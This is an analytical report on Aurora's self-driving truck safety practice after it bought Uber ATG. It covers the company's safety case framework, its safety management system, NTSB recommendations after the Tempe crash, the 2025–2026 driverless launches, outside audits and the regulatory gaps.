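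Aurora already had its own safety programme when it agreed to buy ATG. On the day the deal was announced, Urmson (2020) wrote in *Tenacity and Grit* that ATG's experience would "complement the safety engineering work our team has been doing". The safety report that Aurora published in June 2021 updated an earlier one. Urmson also described engineering habits that the two companies already shared, such as running quick, structured experiments on software.

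On the organisational side, Aurora's outside safety board, its published safety case framework and its public accounts of its safety management system (SMS) all date from the months after the deal, when Beuse was running safety. By August 2021 Aurora was listing an SMS among the practices it was "pursuing". The timing is consistent with Aurora having inherited these practices from ATG, but doesn't prove it. Aurora would probably have needed similar arrangements anyway, because it was getting closer to removing the human operator from its vehicles. The NTSB had also told the whole industry in 2019 what it expected of companies testing on public roads.

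Urmson specifically praised ATG's organisational work, including its efforts to measure whether employees could find and understand its safety policies. This was close to what the NTSB had found missing in 2018. In their joint announcement, the companies went further and credited ATG with having "built a strong safety culture", 13 months after the NTSB had traced the crash to an inadequate one. The NTSB had seen improvement by then, but the announcement contained no evidence for the stronger claim, and both buyer and seller had an interest in praising the business.

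ATG had recently rewritten its entire software platform, according to Urmson, so Aurora did not simply acquire the program that had failed to predict Herzberg's path. At the end of 2021, Aurora still classed the technology it had bought from ATG as unfinished research in its accounts.

### Where the safety case framework came from

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case framework is the general set of claims from which a company builds the case for a particular operation. The company starts with a broad claim, such as that its vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads, breaks it into narrower claims, and attaches evidence to each. It then adapts the claims to the operation. For example, the case for a test car would have to show that the vehicle operator is trained and paying attention, while the case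 for a driverless truck would have to show that it can handle a fault without human help.

Aviation and nuclear power have long used the method. It appeals to self-driving companies because a count of miles driven does not show that a vehicle is safe in any particular setting. Beuse told Congress that "evidence without a claim is simply trivia", and that a claim without evidence is baseless.

ATG published versions of its framework in July 2019 and July 2020. Aurora published one in August 2021 and announced it as a first (Aurora, 2021), but a conference presentation that year listed it as the third version, after ATG's two.

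The two descriptions are compatible because Aurora's claim was narrower than its headline suggested. Aurora said its framework was the first to apply to both self-driving trucks and passenger vehicles, with one set of claims that the company tailors to each. It did not claim to have published the first framework of any kind, which Urmson had credited to ATG eight months earlier. Aurora also described itself as the only self-driving company "currently operating" to share its framework publicly. It needed that qualification because ATG had shared a framework before it ceased to operate as a separate company.

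Some of what Aurora listed under "industry first" was less new. Aurora stressed that the framework covered the whole enterprise, including people, processes and culture as well as the vehicle, but Urmson had praised ATG for including organisational safety in its approach. The extension to trucks did differ from ATG's work, as ATG had been building a ride-hailing service.

There is good reason to think Aurora's framework descended from ATG's. Aurora had bought the company that owned the earlier framework, and ATG's former safety head was in charge when Aurora produced its own. This does not show how many of ATG's individual claims survived. Aurora called its release an "initial version" and did not mention ATG's framework in the announcement.

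### The closure of recommendation H-19-52

Some time after the two companies agreed on the sale, the NTSB closed H-19-52, its recommendation that ATG complete its safety management system, with the grade "Exceeds Recommended Action". Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, gave the fullest explanation in an interview that Aurora (2021) published on 17 June 2021, after he had spoken at the company.

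Sumwalt called the grade "definitely rare" and said that only five other highway safety recommendations had received it since 2010. He credited ATG with working proactively with regulators to learn from its mistakes. He said a big part of that work was setting up an SMS and promoting the idea to the rest of the industry. ATG may have earned the word "exceeds" for the promotion, since the recommendation covered only its own system.

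The date of the closure is unclear. Aurora's interviewer said in June 2021 that the NTSB had "recently" closed the recommendation, and Sumwalt answered on that basis. But the NTSB's web page *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives the date as 26 April 2024. The interview is the stronger evidence, and it suggests the closure had happened by mid-2021, because the chairman discussed it as settled. The web page's year could be a mistake for 2021, which would fit "recently", or the date could refer to a later administrative step, but both explanations are guesses.

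The closure date matters because ATG's target for a full SMS was 2024. A closure in April 2024 would fit that timetable, but a closure by June 2021 means the NTSB was satisfied about three years before ATG had expected to finish. ATG may have moved faster than planned, or the agency may have accepted a working system that still had parts to add. Sumwalt's phrase, "standing up an SMS", more naturally describes establishing a system than finishing one.

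In either case, the grade was for ATG's response and did not certify Aurora's system, which Aurora was still building. A month after the interview, Aurora published *Self Driving and SMS* (2021), subtitled "How We Are Implementing our Safety Management System", and in February 2022 Beuse told Congress that "we are building our SMS". The closure therefore does not prove that Aurora had a finished SMS in 2021. The unfinished work is not a sign of neglect, because merging two companies would have meant reworking their procedures even if ATG's had been complete.

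The NTSB's page gives no closing date for its two recommendations to NHTSA on safety self-assessments. According to the page, no federal rule requires companies testing automated vehicles on public roads to manage safety risk. Aurora was legally free to keep, change or drop the system ATG had built.

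## Aurora's safety practice and its driverless trucks, 2021 to 2026

Aurora built its safety management system (SMS) on the four parts that the NTSB had asked ATG to adopt. The fullest account is in Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025*, the fourth edition of the company's voluntary self-assessment for NHTSA.

### How the safety management system works

Any employee, contractor or vendor can file a Safety Concern Report, and Aurora promises not to punish anyone for filing one. Safety staff work with the relevant specialists to look for the root cause, then assign a fix. Each risk has a "process owner", the head of a function such as software, hardware or operations, and the whole company rates risks on the same matrix. Managers can accept smaller risks. Larger ones go to the Safety Review Board, a group of senior leaders chaired by the chief executive, according to Aurora's *Voluntary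 Safety Self-Assessment* of late 2022. Any employee can also ask the company to ground the fleet, and a team from several departments decides whether to ground it.

Unlike ATG before the crash, Aurora has a separate safety department, led by Beuse, and its chief executive, Urmson, is accountable for safety. But the executives responsible for the risks also sit on the board that decides whether to accept them, and the board can accept a risk even after the system has failed the relevant test. Every company needs someone with the authority to accept the risk that remains, but Aurora's safety reports do not list the risks its board has accepted.

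The best outside evidence on the system is an audit that Aurora commissioned in 2024 from TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company. Over two months, the auditors reviewed documents and interviewed Urmson, safety leaders and randomly chosen employees. They assessed the system against guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group whose standards work Aurora takes part in. Aurora announced that the auditors had found the system proactive, responsible and thorough, but did not mention any shortcomings they may have found.

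### How the safety case works

The SMS deals with risks as they arise, while the safety case is Aurora's argument that a particular operation is ready for the road. Its overall claim is that the company's self-driving vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Aurora divides this into five top claims:

- G1, proficient: the vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation.
- G2, fail-safe: the vehicle is acceptably safe when it has a fault or failure.
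- G3, continuously improving: the company evaluates and corrects every potential safety issue it identifies that poses an unreasonable risk.
- G4, resilient: the vehicle is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and in unavoidable events.
- G5, trustworthy: the company behind the vehicle is trustworthy.

Aurora (2022) describes how it turns this framework into a case for one operation. Staff pick the claims that apply, about 200 for a vehicle with an operator on a public road and almost 500 for one without an operator. Each claim goes to a team, which gathers evidence, and the company then assesses whether the evidence is good enough. The Safety Review Board approves the operation, attaches conditions or postpones it.

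The driverless case has more claims because the vehicle must now do what the person did.

One claim about operators bears directly on Tempe. Its wording appears in a reprint of the 2021 framework on a Chinese trade website, 电子技术应用's *Aurora自动驾驶安全案例框架* (2021). It follows from the overall claim in these steps:

1. The vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation (G1).
2. The company operates the vehicle as its operational concept intends (G1.4).
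3. The operator can plan and carry out the correct driving response (G1.4.1.10).
4. Tests with deliberately introduced faults show that the operator can control the vehicle (G1.4.1.10.1), and the company keeps evaluating the operator's performance (G1.4.1.10.2).

The evidence for the last step would be test records and evaluations. Fault tests alone would probably not have exposed the problem in Tempe, because Rafaela Vasquez was able to brake but wasn't looking at the road, and operators tend to pay attention when they know they're being tested. Continual evaluation and driver monitoring systems are more relevant. This kind of safety case also emphasises driver monitoring, according to Beuse and Lieu's *Assurance Through Safety Cases* (2023).

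Aurora has said more about the evidence for G5.1.1.1.3, the claim that it continually reviews industry standards and best practices and documents how it adheres to them. Beuse and Lieu suggest that the evidence might include a procedure for finding new standards, a library of standards, and records of how Aurora conforms to them. They would also expect each standard to be traced to engineering requirements under G1.

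An outsider could check all of this, but ATG also had written rules and failed to enforce them. To address this problem, Aurora also requires "process evidence", such as internal audits confirming that staff follow procedures, according to its *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021). The reliability of that evidence depends on how independent the auditors are.

### The outside review of the safety case

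In early 2026 Aurora hired Edge Case, a company that assesses the safety of autonomous systems, to review its safety case. Over three months Edge Case examined the structure of the whole case and a sample of claims it chose. Its benchmarks included UL 4600, a voluntary standard for judging how thorough a safety case is. In June Edge Case announced that the case was well structured, in line with industry best practice and actively maintained. It also said it had confirmed that Aurora's claims "are backed by hard facts". That statement is difficult to assess because Edge Case didn't disclose the size of the sample or the number of claims that fell short.

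Aurora and Edge Case have close ties. Urmson sits on Edge Case's board of directors. Edge Case disclosed this and said he plays no part in selecting projects or influencing reports. An Edge Case engineer, Victoria Nneji, had advised ATG and was on Aurora's Safety Advisory Board in early 2022. She had left the advisory board by 2025, when four of its five members had served on ATG's original board.

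A reviewer without these ties would have been more persuasive, though the ties do not make the findings wrong. Aurora probably could have found such a reviewer, since Waymo (2025) had TÜV SÜD audit its safety case programme.

### Aurora's practice beside the Tempe findings

| Finding in Tempe | Aurora's stated practice | Outside evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing safety leadership | Separate safety department; accountable chief executive | TÜV SÜD praised the department's independence | Executives help judge risks in their own functions |
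| Weak operator oversight | Cameras that flag distraction; inspections; concern reports | TÜV SÜD audited the SMS as a whole | Safety reports give no counts of violations |
| Automation complacency | Phone and smartwatch ban; attention monitoring; fatigue programme | No published test of how well these work | Some test trips have only one operator |
| Lost redundancy | Backup steering, braking, power and computing | Edge Case sampled claims but did not list them | Aurora does not state whether the truck's factory emergency braking stays on |
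| Poor hazard response | Early slowing or steering; action to soften unavoidable crashes | The same sample | Published performance results come from Aurora's own simulations |

Aurora's test trucks can carry two vehicle operators. The pilot sits at the controls, while the co-pilot watches the software on a laptop, warns the pilot of anything unusual and takes notes. As Aurora prepared for its driverless launch, it began making some trips with only the pilot. ATG made a similar change in 2017.

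Aurora uses a single pilot only when the software is nearly ready for release and performs well enough that the company sees no need for a co-pilot. Its pilots also have an attention monitor, which Vasquez did not. But operators become more complacent as automation becomes more reliable, so the software's good performance is also a reason to watch the pilot more closely.

Aurora's pilots follow the federal limits for truck drivers, which allow up to 11 hours of driving in a shift, compared with the four hours ATG allowed after the crash. Aurora encourages pilots to drive less in demanding conditions, and argues that its fatigue programme accounts for individual differences, which fixed limits do not.

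The backup systems protect mainly against broken parts, which were not the problem in Tempe. A second braking system does not help if no computer activates the brakes. The Volvo's own emergency braking could have acted independently of ATG's software, so it matters whether Aurora keeps an equivalent.

Aurora's handling of hazards improves on ATG's in 2018. If its system cannot avoid a collision, it tries to reduce the impact. Its long-range lidar also measures an object's velocity immediately, without the tracking history that ATG's software kept discarding. This would have helped only partly in Tempe, because this type of lidar directly measures only movement towards or away from the sensor. It could have shown that Elaine Herzberg was not riding up the lane with the traffic, but the software would still have had to track her sideways movement to detect that she was crossing.

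Aurora also recreated fatal crashes involving human-driven heavy trucks on its Dallas–Houston route from 2018 to 2022. It found that its system would have prevented all 29 crashes initiated by a vehicle the system could have been driving. This test was broader than ATG's simulation of the Tempe crash, but like ATG, Aurora tested its own software on crashes it already knew about, and the figure excludes crashes that other vehicles initiated. Because pedestrians are rare on highways, Aurora also stages encounters on closed tracks with people standing, crouching or lying in the road.

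### The Texas launch and the observer

In its 2022 self-assessment, Aurora repeated a pledge not to launch its trucking product until it had completed the safety case for its first driverless operation. It restated the pledge in March 2025, when it said it was close to finishing the case for Dallas to Houston, and announced the launch on 1 May. Trucking Dive named its partners as Uber Freight and the trucking company Hirschbach Motor Lines. Aurora itself had set the condition for launching and decided that it had been met. Edge Case's review came about a year later.

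An observer rode in the back on some of the early trips. Urmson's *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (2025) announced on 16 May that the observer would move to the driver's seat. PACCAR, which made the trucks, had asked for this "because of certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform". Urmson wrote that the change was not necessary for safety, citing nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests behind the safety case. He did not identify the parts, and PACCAR declined to comment, according to Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025), so the public explanation comes only from Aurora.

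Accounts differed on the observer's role. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025) described an observer who could "intervene if needed". Urmson wrote that the observer would not operate the truck and that the automated system would remain responsible for all driving, including pulling over. FreightWaves' *Aurora keeps person in the driver’s seat for driverless hauls* called the observer "window dressing". These accounts are compatible if the observer could reach the controls but had no duty to use them.

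### Trucks without observers

In July 2026 Aurora launched second-generation trucks that run without observers. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that the engineering company Roush aims to reach a production rate of 1,000 Aurora-equipped trucks a year by the end of 2026. FleetOwner's subject tags link the launch to the International LT, which PACCAR does not make. If Aurora did change trucks, PACCAR's request no longer applied, and Aurora could remove the observer even if no one had resolved the concern about PACCAR's parts.

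Aurora's trucks had driven nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026. An observer was probably on board for most of them, since they came before the July launch. That is also too few miles to judge the risk of fatal crashes with much confidence. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million vehicle miles, and at that rate the chance of a death in 440,000 miles would be only about one in 200.

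Aurora must report certain crashes to NHTSA. No injury or federal investigation involving its driverless trucks has become widely known, but that does not prove there have been none. Regulators have investigated another self-driving company in Texas, Avride. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, NHTSA identified 16 crashes of vehicles using Avride's system, even though all had a safety monitor in the driver's seat.

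Aurora faces this older problem again in California. The state lifted its ban on testing heavy autonomous trucks in April 2026 and gave its first permits to Aurora and a competitor, Kodiak AI, in August. A safety driver must stay behind the wheel. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that the Teamsters union sued on 5 August to have the rules repealed. The union argues that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles avoided a required study of the economic effects and did not properly weigh the risk to other road users. The lawsuit challenges how the state made its rules and does not allege a fault in Aurora's trucks.

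In October 2026 Aurora received a five-year federal exemption from a safety-equipment rule, most likely the one requiring drivers to put warning devices behind a stopped truck, which nobody can do if the cab is empty. Aurora's trucks flash amber lights instead. The exemption removes a practical obstacle, but it is not an endorsement of how well the trucks drive. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported the same month that Aurora expected its 2027 revenue to be 150 percent above its late-2026 level. That growth should soon add miles to the fleet's record, making it more informative about safety.

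### Whether Aurora repeated ATG's decision

ATG and Aurora each removed a person from the vehicle as they gained confidence in the technology, but ATG's second operator, dropped in 2017, and Aurora's observer, dropped in 2026, had different jobs. ATG's emergency logic relied on someone watching the road, so cutting the crew to one weakened a safeguard that the design still needed.

Aurora says its driverless system never relied on the observer. Its remote staff can advise a truck but cannot drive it, and the truck must handle faults and pull over by itself. If that is right, Aurora's safety case did not depend on the observer, and removing the observer took away only a possible extra safeguard. Still, an observer in the driver's seat might have caught a mistake that nobody had foreseen. How often observers took control, and why, would be better evidence than the mileage total.

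The two decisions are therefore less alike than they look. Aurora's use of a single pilot on test trips is closer to ATG's decision, because those trucks still depend on someone paying attention.

### Regulators and the open recommendations

Neither federal law nor Texas law requires anyone outside Aurora to review the safety case for its driverless trucks. Under federal law, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Beuse told Congress in 2022 that Aurora wanted to keep that system. Texas Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, requires companies to get state authorisation to operate driverless vehicles commercially, but the state relies on the companies' own certifications that their vehicles meet the law's conditions.

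The NTSB had asked NHTSA to require and evaluate safety self-assessments as a federal check. NHTSA declined in March 2020, saying that it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information and that it considered voluntary disclosure the best and quickest route to transparency and safety (NHTSA, 2020). It promised to reconsider when there was more agreement, and asked the NTSB to classify its response as acceptable.

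That reasoning has weakened since. Beuse told Congress that the Department of Transportation listed three relevant standards in 2017 and 20 in 2021, and Edge Case reviewed Aurora's safety case in three months. A standard for thoroughness does not settle how much evidence is enough, so a regulator would still have to decide that.

In August 2026 the NTSB's list still gave no closing date for its two recommendations to NHTSA or its two to Arizona, so all four appear to be open. The NTSB closed its recommendation to the association of state officials in December 2020. Arizona's position affects Aurora directly because the company's trucks haul freight autonomously between El Paso and Phoenix. The NTSB says the voluntary reports are of "very limited benefit", partly because many lack meaningful technical information. Aurora's 75-page report is detailed, but readers cannot check the evidence behind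 it.

Beuse and Lieu oppose making safety cases mandatory because they fear that companies would treat them as box-ticking exercises. That is a risk, but a company reviewing its own safety case also has a commercial reason to find it complete. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a middle course called AV STEP, a voluntary programme that would include independent assessments of companies' safety processes. Aurora could decline to join.
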